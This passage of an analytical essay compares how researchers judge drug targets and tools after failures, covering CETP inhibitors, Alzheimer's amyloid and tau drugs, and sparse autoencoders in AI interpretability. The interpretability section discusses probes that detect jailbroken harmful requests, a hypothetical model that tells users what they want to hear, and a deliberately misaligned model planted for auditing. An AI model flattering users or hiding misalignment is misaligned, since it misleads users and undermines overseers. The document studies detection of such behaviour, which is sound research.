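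The second claim calls for caution. Evacetrapib produced no such benefit in 26 months, and anacetrapib's took years to appear. Obicetrapib lowers LDL somewhat more, and the BROADWAY patients may have had more LDL to lose, but a 21 per cent reduction in cardiovascular events within a year would still be remarkably fast. Much of it could easily be due to chance.

European regulators did not rely on it. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026), which uses the drug's brand name, recommended approval in July, giving lower LDL cholesterol as the benefit and making no claim about heart attacks. It also listed hypertension among the most common side effects, a concern given torcetrapib's history, although NewAmsterdam Pharma describes the drug's tolerability as comparable to placebo. The European Commission approved the drug in September on the condition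 that the developers provide further efficacy data, including the final results of PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing.

PREVAIL is the trial that will count heart attacks and deaths in large numbers. It has over 9,500 patients with atherosclerotic disease whose LDL remains too high despite as much treatment as they can tolerate. NewAmsterdam Pharma expected to have enough events for an interim analysis in the last quarter of 2026 and the outcome in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't stop early, the company plans to continue it to the end of 2027.

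The company originally designed PREVAIL to detect a 20 per cent reduction in events, then changed the design to detect a 15 per cent reduction as well. It also changed the main outcome to count all procedures to reopen arteries, not only urgent ones. That adds events and so increases statistical power, but doctors have more discretion over non-urgent procedures. To succeed at the interim stage, obicetrapib must reduce both the four-point main outcome and a stricter outcome that MarketBeat calls three-point. The company has said that the overall event rate is close to that in BROADWAY, but this isn't evidence of a benefit while nobody knows which patients are taking the drug.

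A clear success would show that blocking CETP can prevent cardiovascular events in patients with high LDL. It would not support the HDL hypothesis, because obicetrapib changes both LDL and HDL cholesterol. A failure would count against CETP as a target more than any earlier failure did, because the drug is potent, it lacks the structural features behind torcetrapib's toxicity, and the patients have high LDL for it to lower. The last patient joined in April 2024, so most will have had more than two and a half years of follow-up by the interim review.

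### Vindicated or replaced?

One answer is that the target was modestly vindicated. The hypothesis was that blocking CETP would help patients with cardiovascular disease, and anacetrapib did help them. Anyone who dismissed CETP after torcetrapib, dalcetrapib or evacetrapib therefore did so too soon, and whether the benefit comes from HDL or LDL doesn't matter to a patient who avoids a heart attack.

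The other answer is that researchers kept the protein as a target but replaced the original hypothesis. Companies had hoped that raising HDL would protect the heart in a new way, adding to the benefit of statins. That hope has clearly failed. The remaining rationale is that CETP inhibitors lower LDL, which doctors can already do with statins and other drugs. On this view, a success in PREVAIL would only add support to the LDL hypothesis, which is already well supported.

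"Replaced" seems the better description of what researchers learned, because the reason for pursuing a target affects how they test it. The evacetrapib trial mostly enrolled patients whose LDL was already under control, which suits a drug meant to work through HDL. PREVAIL enrolls patients whose LDL is too high. The rationale also determines which compounds look promising. A stronger successor to dalcetrapib is worth developing if the benefit comes from raising HDL, but it would waste money if the benefit comes from lowering LDL and the new drug still leaves LDL unchanged.

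If a target's supporters can always find a new reason to pursue it, no trial will ever count against it. The change from HDL to LDL is more defensible because evidence from statins and genetics independently supported the new rationale, and because PREVAIL could still refute the claim that blocking CETP is a useful way to lower LDL. A developer who stops claiming that RMU removes knowledge, and says instead that RMU usefully hides it, has made a similar change and needs separate evidence for the new claim.

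CETP inhibitors now have a third rationale, in Alzheimer's disease. In September 2026 NewAmsterdam Pharma announced the first dose in SPINOZA, a phase 2b trial of obicetrapib in about 400 people with biological signs of the disease but no symptoms. In BROADWAY, the drug had lowered p-tau217, a blood marker of Alzheimer's, with the largest effect in people with two copies of the risk gene variant APOE4. In January 2026 the company reported that effect as a 20.5 per cent reduction relative to placebo, based on 29 patients. This is far weaker evidence than there is for LDL, and p-tau217 is also a surrogate. A good result in SPINOZA would support a new target hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease, but it would not make up for a failure in PREVAIL.

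## Sparse autoencoders: a disappointing tool and the case for interpretability

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. It became a popular tool in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had detected harmful requests less well than a much simpler method, and that the team would make research on them a lower priority.

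That failure could count against the technique itself, if training a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the concepts a model uses. It could also count against the technique's assumption that models represent concepts as separable directions in their activations. If that assumption is false, no tool that looks for such directions can work. Or the failure could count against the broader approach of making AI safer by understanding models' internals.

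### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model computes thousands of activations for each token of text. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. If the model instead represents each concept as a direction (a particular combination of activations), and any piece of text involves only a few concepts, it should be possible to list the directions and see which ones a given text uses.

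The autoencoder takes the list of activations *x* and computes a longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and training sets the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. Each entry of *z* is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. The rebuilt activations *x̂* are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus a fixed offset. Training minimises

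loss = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is *λ* times the sum of the latents' strengths. A larger *λ* leaves fewer latents active but usually makes the reconstruction worse. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* strongest latents. One autoencoder for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents, and about 114 of them are active on a typical token.

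Researchers don't specify which concepts a sparse autoencoder should find, so they label its latents after training. To label a latent, they collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They can then score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic manipulated this direction to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its responses.

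The loss doesn't measure whether the latents match concepts the model uses. Reconstruction error, sparsity and label scores are all surrogate endpoints. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in DeepMind's March 2025 post how label scores can mislead. In their example, most of an autoencoder's latents would each detect one pair of adjacent words, while a few uninterpretable latents would do all the reconstruction. The average label score would be excellent, but the autoencoder would explain almost nothing about the model.

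### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder against, so Smith and colleagues chose a practical task on which a good autoencoder should help, detecting whether a user wants something harmful. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

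The simple method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of Gemma 2 9B's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The competing probe could use only a few of the autoencoder's latents. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The team measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent could not even fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only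 about half the gap.

DeepMind also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations *x̂* instead of the originals. This lowered AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost information in the model that mattered for recognising harm in new situations. This is evidence against the technique, at least as DeepMind had trained it.

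The same experiment mildly supports the assumption about directions, since a linear probe is itself a direction and this one worked almost perfectly. But its direction might blend dozens of concepts. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of reasons for the autoencoder's poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would perform poorly. The autoencoder may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have learned the accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, so that training a probe on its output would not favor the signal.

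The comparison disadvantaged the autoencoder more than the scores suggest. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the autoencoder could have matched it but not beaten it by a meaningful margin. The autoencoder also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of its latents, for question marks, separated the two classes because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too.

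The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It did not call them useless, and still considered interpreting a model's activations a crucial problem. It also wrote that its own result would not have justified changing course without similar failures elsewhere.

### More tasks, and a test of steering

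*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of those failures. It tested whether a researcher with five ordinary probing methods would benefit from adding autoencoder probes, using 113 classification tasks such as recognising basketball players' names or happy tweets. For each task, the method that did best on validation data was scored on separate test data. With plentiful data, the autoencoder was chosen on 14 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoder probes were expected to do better when data was scarce, positive examples were rare or labels were wrong, but they brought no meaningful average gain in those conditions either.

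One latent that seemed well labelled detected something closer to an English expression than to the concept its label named. The latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using probes that drew on the whole prompt instead of its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared whenever the researchers worked hard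 on the baseline.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts. To steer a model toward a concept, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activations, then check whether the concept appears in its answers. Difference in means, a very simple way to get such a direction, takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines the presence of the concept with the answer's relevance and fluency.

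| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows help distinguish problems with the latents from problems with their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its automatic label, detection improved almost to the level of the best methods, but steering did not improve. Bad labels therefore caused most of the autoencoder's deficit in detection but don't explain its deficit in steering.

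The ReFT-r1 result matters more for the assumption about directions. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction for each concept, yet it steered more than three times as well as the autoencoder. Useful directions evidently existed but the autoencoder had not provided them, which counts against the autoencoder, much as a successful second drug would show that the first had been a poor test of their shared target. Prompting beat every method that works on activations, which is a reason to doubt that anyone needs interpretability for steering.

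In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the *AxBench* result. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, the autoencoder steered nearly as well as LoRA. This suggests that *AxBench* underestimated the autoencoder's directions. However, LoRA had itself scored well below prompting, and needing supervision removes part of the autoencoder's appeal, which was that researchers didn't have to specify in advance what to look for.

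These negative results are also less independent than they look, because all three teams worked on Gemma 2 models with autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a collection DeepMind trained, although Smith and colleagues retrained theirs. A flaw in that collection could have spoiled all three tests, just as a drug company's near-identical compounds can all fail to engage their target. Two further experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues make this explanation less likely. They replicated their core results on a Llama model with a different set of autoencoders. They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones.

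### Interpretable features in a random network

Researchers were initially enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders partly because their latents looked sensible. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how informative that appearance is. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so an autoencoder should find no learned concepts in it.

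In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, label scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. In a control that replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, the labels did little better than chance. The scoring method can therefore detect the absence of structure, but it can't distinguish structure the model learned from structure already in the text. Language is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network seems to preserve much of that structure.

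A high label score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. The blood test that seemed to confirm iniparib's action on PARP had a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues did find differences between the trained and random networks. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The gap in label scores between trained and random networks was also larger in the smallest models.

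*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, data built so that the true features were known. Three of the four designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor surrogate for finding the true features, just as higher HDL cholesterol was for preventing heart attacks.

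This experiment is among the cleanest evidence against the technique, because the separable features were built in and the autoencoders still missed most of them. It doesn't show whether real models have such features. The result may also depend on the kind of data, since Heap and colleagues found that a standard autoencoder could recover the features of a smaller artificial dataset almost perfectly, given enough latents and the right sparsity penalty.

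### Does the failure count against interpretability?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed DeepMind's reading of its result in an online exchange with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors become more reliable when they depend on a few concepts that people understand. If they don't, he argued, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, and he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting. Nanda replied that a practical tool should work on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

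The information lost in reconstruction supports Nanda, because that loss is a defect of the autoencoder whether or not the task is a good test. But Marks points out that the test lacked a positive control, since nobody had shown that a perfect decomposition would pass it. Smith and colleagues admit they are less sure that it would than when they began. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the same gap and propose experiments on models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features.

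The linear probe detected harmful intent from a model's internals with little compute, which is useful for safety. But it gave almost no understanding of how the model works, and Marks does not count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability. The result favours using a model's internals to make AI safer, but it does not support the stronger claim that researchers need to understand them.

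Marks hopes sparse autoencoders will help where no one can collect the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user wants to hear may give identical answers to every question whose answer the user knows. It would then be hard to separate examples of honest answers from flattering ones. Marks had used an autoencoder to remove a gender bias from a classifier without any data that isolated gender. Later work showed that deleting gendered words did well on the same task, so he now considers his result weaker evidence than he had thought, though he still defends the argument.

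### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a broader defence. In the tests that autoencoders failed, researchers named a concept in advance and used the autoencoder to detect or add it. Both tasks have good alternatives. Researchers can detect a concept with a probe on the original activations, which has an advantage because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the originals. They can add a concept with a prompt, since developers have already trained language models to follow prompts. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and wants a list of candidates.

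One example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and turned the labels of those latents into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant predictors than those from simpler methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

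In another example, Anthropic researchers studied a model that had written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then rhymed it with "rabbit". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found that a latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the first line ended. The model had apparently planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and interventions on its activations confirmed this. It would have been hard to think of training a probe for "rabbit" at that point.

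An unreliable latent also does less damage in this role. If a label suggests that a certain theme attracts clicks, researchers can check the headlines directly and discard the idea if it is wrong, whereas a safety monitor that depends on the same latent would miss cases.

This defence gives the technique a new purpose after it failed at others. The new purpose needs its own evidence, as CETP drugs did when their rationale changed from raising HDL to lowering LDL. Some evidence exists, but Movva co-wrote both the main supporting study and the defence. Strong baselines have also caught up with autoencoders on some discovery tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues first used latents to notice that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabelled, then found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same errors. Peng and colleagues concede that someone who thinks the most important problems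 involve known concepts could accept their whole argument and still see no reason to work on autoencoders.

### What laboratories use in 2026

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that bear directly on safety, and would measure progress on concrete tasks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these have failed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda has also come to think that the field's most ambitious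 vision is probably dead.

The team has retreated from part of the approach. It no longer expects a complete account of what a model is thinking, but it still believes that looking inside models can make them safer.

Anthropic has turned to a different tool, described in its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that translates activations directly into readable text. The company says sparse autoencoders taught it a great deal but that their outputs remain complex and hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

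This result is more direct evidence about the approach than any of the probing experiments, because interpretability is meant for jobs like finding out what is wrong with a model. The evidence is still preliminary. The developers ran the test themselves, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the field's new direction, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the model writing the explanation may invent it. Fluent text is even more persuasive than a sensible label on a latent, so the random-network control seems at least as necessary here.

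Sparse autoencoders remain in use alongside Anthropic's newer tool. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse and share latents, began hosting that tool in May 2026. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced this in *Natural Language Autoencoders* and also promised more sparse autoencoders.

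## Alzheimer's drugs: how long to defend a target after repeated failure

Amyloid-β (amyloid) is a protein fragment that forms clumps called plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. By 2014, six drugs targeting amyloid had failed in phase 3 trials. Supporters of the target mostly blamed the drugs or the trials, and supporters of sparse autoencoders later defended their technique in a similar way. The amyloid supporters were partly right, because two antibodies that clear plaques have since slowed patients' decline. But the benefit is so small that researchers still disagree about whether it matters to patients.

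### The amyloid hypothesis and its genetic basis

Two enzymes, β-secretase and γ-secretase, each make one cut in a larger protein called APP to release amyloid. Hardy and Higgins proposed in 1992 that amyloid deposits cause Alzheimer's disease. According to *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline*, they held that the loss of brain cells, the dementia and the tangles of a second protein, tau, all follow from those deposits.

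The genetic evidence for amyloid as a drug target is strong. Some families carry mutations in the genes APP, PSEN1 or PSEN2 that change how much amyloid the body makes, or in which forms, and cause early-onset Alzheimer's disease. Another APP variant, A673T, makes β-secretase cut the protein less often. *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience* (Chmielewski, 2026) treats this variant as evidence that a lifelong reduction in amyloid can lower the risk of Alzheimer's. So amyloid has Mendelian support, the kind that best predicts a drug's success, and the direction of the effect is clear.

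But a gene variant acts from birth, and most trials enrol people who already have symptoms. Chmielewski finds the hypothesis most persuasive as an account of how the disease starts. A company that wants to treat patients also needs evidence that lowering amyloid still helps once the disease is under way, and genetics provides little of it. Doubts also arose early because the amount and location of plaques correlate poorly with brain cell loss and the severity of dementia, while tau tangles correlate much better with both.

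### Six failures in phase 3

In *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, John Hardy, who had co-proposed the hypothesis, and Eric Karran reviewed the six programmes, none of which had met its primary outcome. They asked four questions about each drug. What hypothesis was the programme testing? Did the preclinical data support it? Did the early trials establish that the drug had the intended effect in people, and how solid were the phase 2 results? What did phase 3 show?

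| Drug | Intended effect | Evidence of engagement | Patients in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramiprosate | Stop amyloid from clumping | Nobody showed that it bound amyloid in patients | 1,052 |
| Tarenflurbil | Shift production towards shorter forms of amyloid | Far too little reached the brain | 1,646 |
| Semagacestat | Block γ-secretase | Cut the production of new amyloid by about half | 2,600 planned |
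| Bapineuzumab | Clear plaques | Slight effect on plaques | about 4,570 |
| Solanezumab | Draw amyloid out of the brain through the blood | Bound amyloid in the blood but did not affect plaques | 2,040 |
| Gammagard | Supply mixed antibodies from donated blood | No rise in blood amyloid, which binding should have caused | 390 |

Karran and Hardy concluded that most of these drugs had never been shown to engage their target. Tramiprosate was meant to stop amyloid from clumping, which should have left more of it dissolved in the spinal fluid, but in phase 2 the level of one form fell by up to 70 per cent. The developers took this as encouragement and went on to phase 3.

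Tarenflurbil could hardly have worked. In cell cultures, it took about 250 micromoles per litre to produce half the drug's maximum effect. The brains of treated mice contained between 1 and 2.6 micromoles per litre, about a hundredth of that or less. In a phase 1 trial, healthy older people on the highest dose had about 1.2 micromoles per litre in their spinal fluid, and their amyloid did not fall at any dose. If the drug's effect follows the simple formula for binding, a concentration 200 times lower than the one that produces half the maximum effect would produce about 0.5% of the maximum.

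The developers nevertheless ran a phase 2 trial in 210 patients and analysed those with mild and moderate disease separately. Mild patients on the high dose lost everyday abilities more slowly than mild patients on placebo, but moderate patients on that dose did worse than their placebo group on all three main measures. Karran and Hardy suspect that the mild placebo group had declined unusually fast. The phase 3 trial found no benefit. Nobody checked in either trial whether patients' amyloid had shifted towards the shorter forms, so the failure is almost no evidence about whether amyloid is a good target, just as iniparib's failure was almost no evidence about PARP.

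Bapineuzumab is a less clear case. In a small phase 2 imaging study, the amyloid signal on PET scans fell by 8.5 per cent in 19 treated patients and rose by 16.9 per cent in seven on placebo. In phase 3, the signal did not fall below its starting level. A higher dose might have cleared more amyloid, but higher doses also caused more brain swelling, which affected 27 per cent of phase 2 patients at the top dose. Karran and Hardy concluded that the benefit of clearing plaques had yet to be tested. The scans support this conclusion, though it may sound convenient coming from one of the hypothesis's originators.

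### Drugs that did cut amyloid production

Semagacestat's developers had much better evidence that the drug engaged its target. They gave volunteers a labelled amino acid, which the body builds into new proteins, and sampled their spinal fluid every hour for up to 36 hours. The two doses later used in phase 3 cut the brain's amyloid production by 47 and 52 per cent over 12 hours. Yet in phase 3, patients on the higher dose lost everyday abilities faster than those on placebo, and treated patients had more skin cancers and infections.

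γ-secretase cuts many proteins besides APP, including Notch, which helps dividing cells determine what they will become. Karran and Hardy think the harm probably came from disturbing these other proteins. If so, the failure counts heavily against γ-secretase as a target but less against amyloid, since the harm might have hidden a real benefit from lowering it.

Merck's verubecestat blocks β-secretase instead, which mimics the effect of the protective A673T variant. Blocking this enzyme had reversed symptoms in animals. When Karran and Hardy wrote, results were pending from two phase 3 trials, one in patients with mild to moderate dementia and one in people whose memory problems had not yet become dementia. Verubecestat lowered amyloid in the spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent but did not help patients in either trial. In the trial of people without dementia, some measures suggested that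 it made their thinking slightly worse.

The drug acted on its target, so this failure is strong evidence against the claim that cutting amyloid production helps people who already have symptoms. It is weaker evidence about removing plaques, because cutting production leaves most existing plaques in place. In mice, γ-secretase inhibitors prevented new plaques but did not clear old ones. The result also does not show what would happen if people took such a drug for decades before they fell ill, which is closer to what the A673T variant does.

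### Antibodies that clear plaques

Lecanemab and donanemab do remove plaques, and the FDA approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Their phase 3 trials measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and everyday functioning. Over about 18 months, patients on lecanemab declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo, or 27 per cent more slowly. For donanemab the difference was 0.7 points, or 29 per cent.

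In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that anti-amyloid antibodies have a trivial effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* covers 17 trials with 20,342 participants. According to HealthDay's *Amyloid-Beta-Targeted MAbs Have Little Impact in MCI, Mild Alzheimer Disease Dementia* (2026), the difference was 0.11 standard deviations in thinking and 0.12 in severity. Deaths did not increase, but for every 1,000 people on an antibody, 119 developed brain swelling, compared with 12 on placebo. Many of the trials did not distinguish swelling that caused symptoms from swelling visible only on a scan.

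Eisai, which makes lecanemab, objected that Cochrane had combined approved drugs with ineffective ones (Newsmax, *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit*, 2026). The nine antibodies the review set out to assess include bapineuzumab and solanezumab, which did little or nothing to plaques. Including such drugs in an average can hide a real effect. If half the patients took antibodies with an effect of 0.24 standard deviations and the other half took antibodies with no effect, the average would be 0.12, which describes neither group.

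So the objection is right about the averages, but Eisai divides the drugs the wrong way. If reviewers leave out antibodies because they did not help patients, the remaining ones are bound to look effective. They should divide the drugs by how much plaque each one removed, and keep any that removed a lot and still failed.

Edo Richard, the review's senior author, says that amyloid removal does not correlate with clinical benefit, which seems too strong. Solanezumab did not clear plaques and missed its main goals, while lecanemab and donanemab cleared them and slowed decline a little. But a few drugs are weak evidence of a correlation, and brain swelling may have led some patients to guess they were not on placebo, which could inflate a small benefit.

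Each antibody's own result is also modest. Biogen, which develops Alzheimer's drugs, says that clinicians generally consider a one-point difference on the CDR-SB highly meaningful. Neither antibody reached that in 18 months, and a patient might not notice a half-point difference. Eisai replies that patients continue to benefit over four years, but long follow-up without a placebo group can't establish how large the benefit is.

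Cochrane advised researchers to turn to other mechanisms. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, answered that amyloid drugs remain a valid avenue but "not a silver bullet" (quoted in Clinical Services Journal's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect, Cochrane review finds*). Cochrane's advice looks reasonable for people who already have symptoms. Lecanemab and donanemab engaged their target thoroughly, so a more efficient plaque remover probably wouldn't do much better. The evidence doesn't extend to people without symptoms, because every trial Cochrane reviewed enrolled patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia.

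### Tau and diranersen

Tau was the obvious alternative to amyloid because it tracks the severity of dementia more closely. Antibodies against tau had disappointing results, but many of them act on tau outside brain cells, while the tangles form inside. Those failures may therefore be weak evidence about whether lowering tau inside cells would help.

Diranersen instead makes cells produce less tau. It is a short synthetic strand of genetic material, injected into the spinal fluid, that binds to the RNA carrying the instructions for making the protein. In July 2026 Biogen (2026) presented the results of CELIA, a phase 2 trial in 416 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Tau in the spinal fluid fell by an average of 50 to 65 per cent across the doses. PET scans of 131 participants also showed less tau in every brain region examined. This is excellent evidence of target engagement by the standards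 of earlier tau drugs.

The trial's primary endpoint was a dose response on the CDR-SB at 76 weeks, meaning that higher doses should have slowed decline more. CELIA did not meet it, and the results ran in the opposite direction:

| Slowing of decline compared with placebo | 60 mg every six months (60 patients) | 115 mg every six months (115 patients) | 115 mg every three months (116 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
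| CDR-SB | 26% (0.54 points) | 14% (0.28 points) | 9% (0.18 points) |
| ADAS-Cog13, a test of thinking | 42% | 32% | 29% |
| MMSE, a short test of thinking | 50% | 34% | 38% |
| ADCOMS, a combined score | 23% | 21% | 7% |

A separate questionnaire on daily functioning showed no difference from placebo at 18 months. Biogen says most of the differences at the lowest dose were nominally significant, meaning significant before any adjustment for the number of comparisons.

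The reversal is puzzling because higher doses lowered tau more, as ADDF, a foundation that funds Alzheimer's research, points out. Higher doses had also seemed to work better in the earlier phase 1b trial. BioWorld (2026) reports that those results were clear enough for Biogen to make dose response the main test in CELIA. BioCentury's *Biogen finds Alzheimer's path for tau ASO despite mixed data* (2026) reports that when the trial missed its endpoint, the company could not explain why the low dose had done best, but decided to take that dose into phase 3.

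Rob Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, suggests in Smithsonian magazine's *Experimental Alzheimer's Drug That Fights a Tough-to-Target Protein Shows Promise* that chance could explain the results, because the groups and effects were small. The lowest-dose group was also the smallest, so chance could affect its results the most.

Alternatively, higher doses may have done harm that cancelled part of the benefit. Confusion was more common at those doses. Adam Boxer, a neurologist who works on a competing tau drug, told Science that the confusion might be an off-target effect or, more worryingly, a result of lowering tau itself. MarketBeat's *Biogen Backs Alzheimer's Tau Drug for Phase 3 Despite Trial Miss* reports Biogen's reply that most cases began within a week of an injection, too soon for the fall in tau to be responsible. That is a fair argument about the confusion, but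 it doesn't rule out slower harm from too little tau. If patients on the high doses who never became confused also did worse than those on the low dose, confusion would be a poor explanation for the reversal.

In November 2026 Biogen announced results at 96 weeks. The lowest dose had slowed decline on the CDR-SB by 38 per cent, or 1.09 points, up from 26 per cent. Slowing on the MMSE fell from 50 to 38 per cent, but it increased on the other four measures, including the questionnaire on daily functioning, where it rose from 0 to 30 per cent.

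These figures come from an extension in which everyone knew they were getting the drug. Biogen compared patients who had taken diranersen throughout with patients from the placebo group, who had by then received one dose or none. Neurologist Hanul Bhandari, interviewed in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026), gives this comparison and the lack of a dose response as reasons to wait for phase 3.

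Biogen's own numbers are another reason for caution. They imply that the placebo group declined by about 2.1 points in the first 76 weeks and about 0.8 more in the next 20, a noticeably faster weekly rate. The disease may have been speeding up, but part of the growing gap between drug and placebo still comes from the placebo group's faster decline. Karran and Hardy suspected the same of tarenflurbil's phase 2 result.

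CELIA is encouraging evidence for tau as a target but falls well short of validating it. Lowering tau was associated with slower decline at every dose on most measures, but the patients whose tau fell most benefited least on the CDR-SB.

### Fair revisions and excuses

Critics say supporters of the amyloid hypothesis let no result count against it. *Alzheimer's Amyloid Hypothesis and Antibody Therapy* argues that supporters have shifted the burden of proof onto doubters. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* argues that finding people with plenty of amyloid and no symptoms, or with little amyloid and severe symptoms, could in principle refute the hypothesis, and that researchers have repeatedly found both. In the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, more than 60 per cent of people over 85 had significant amyloid, but fewer than 10 per cent developed dementia. Supporters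 responded with new assumptions, for example that small soluble clumps of amyloid do the damage or that the damage takes decades to appear.

These observations are weaker evidence against the amyloid hypothesis than they sound. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it, and amyloid could likewise cause Alzheimer's even if some people with plaques never develop symptoms. A confirmed diagnosis of Alzheimer's requires plaques, so doctors would usually say that a patient with severe symptoms and no amyloid has some other dementia. The definition therefore rules out that kind of counterexample. The better test is to change the amount of amyloid and see what happens to patients, so it matters how supporters of the hypothesis explain failed trials.

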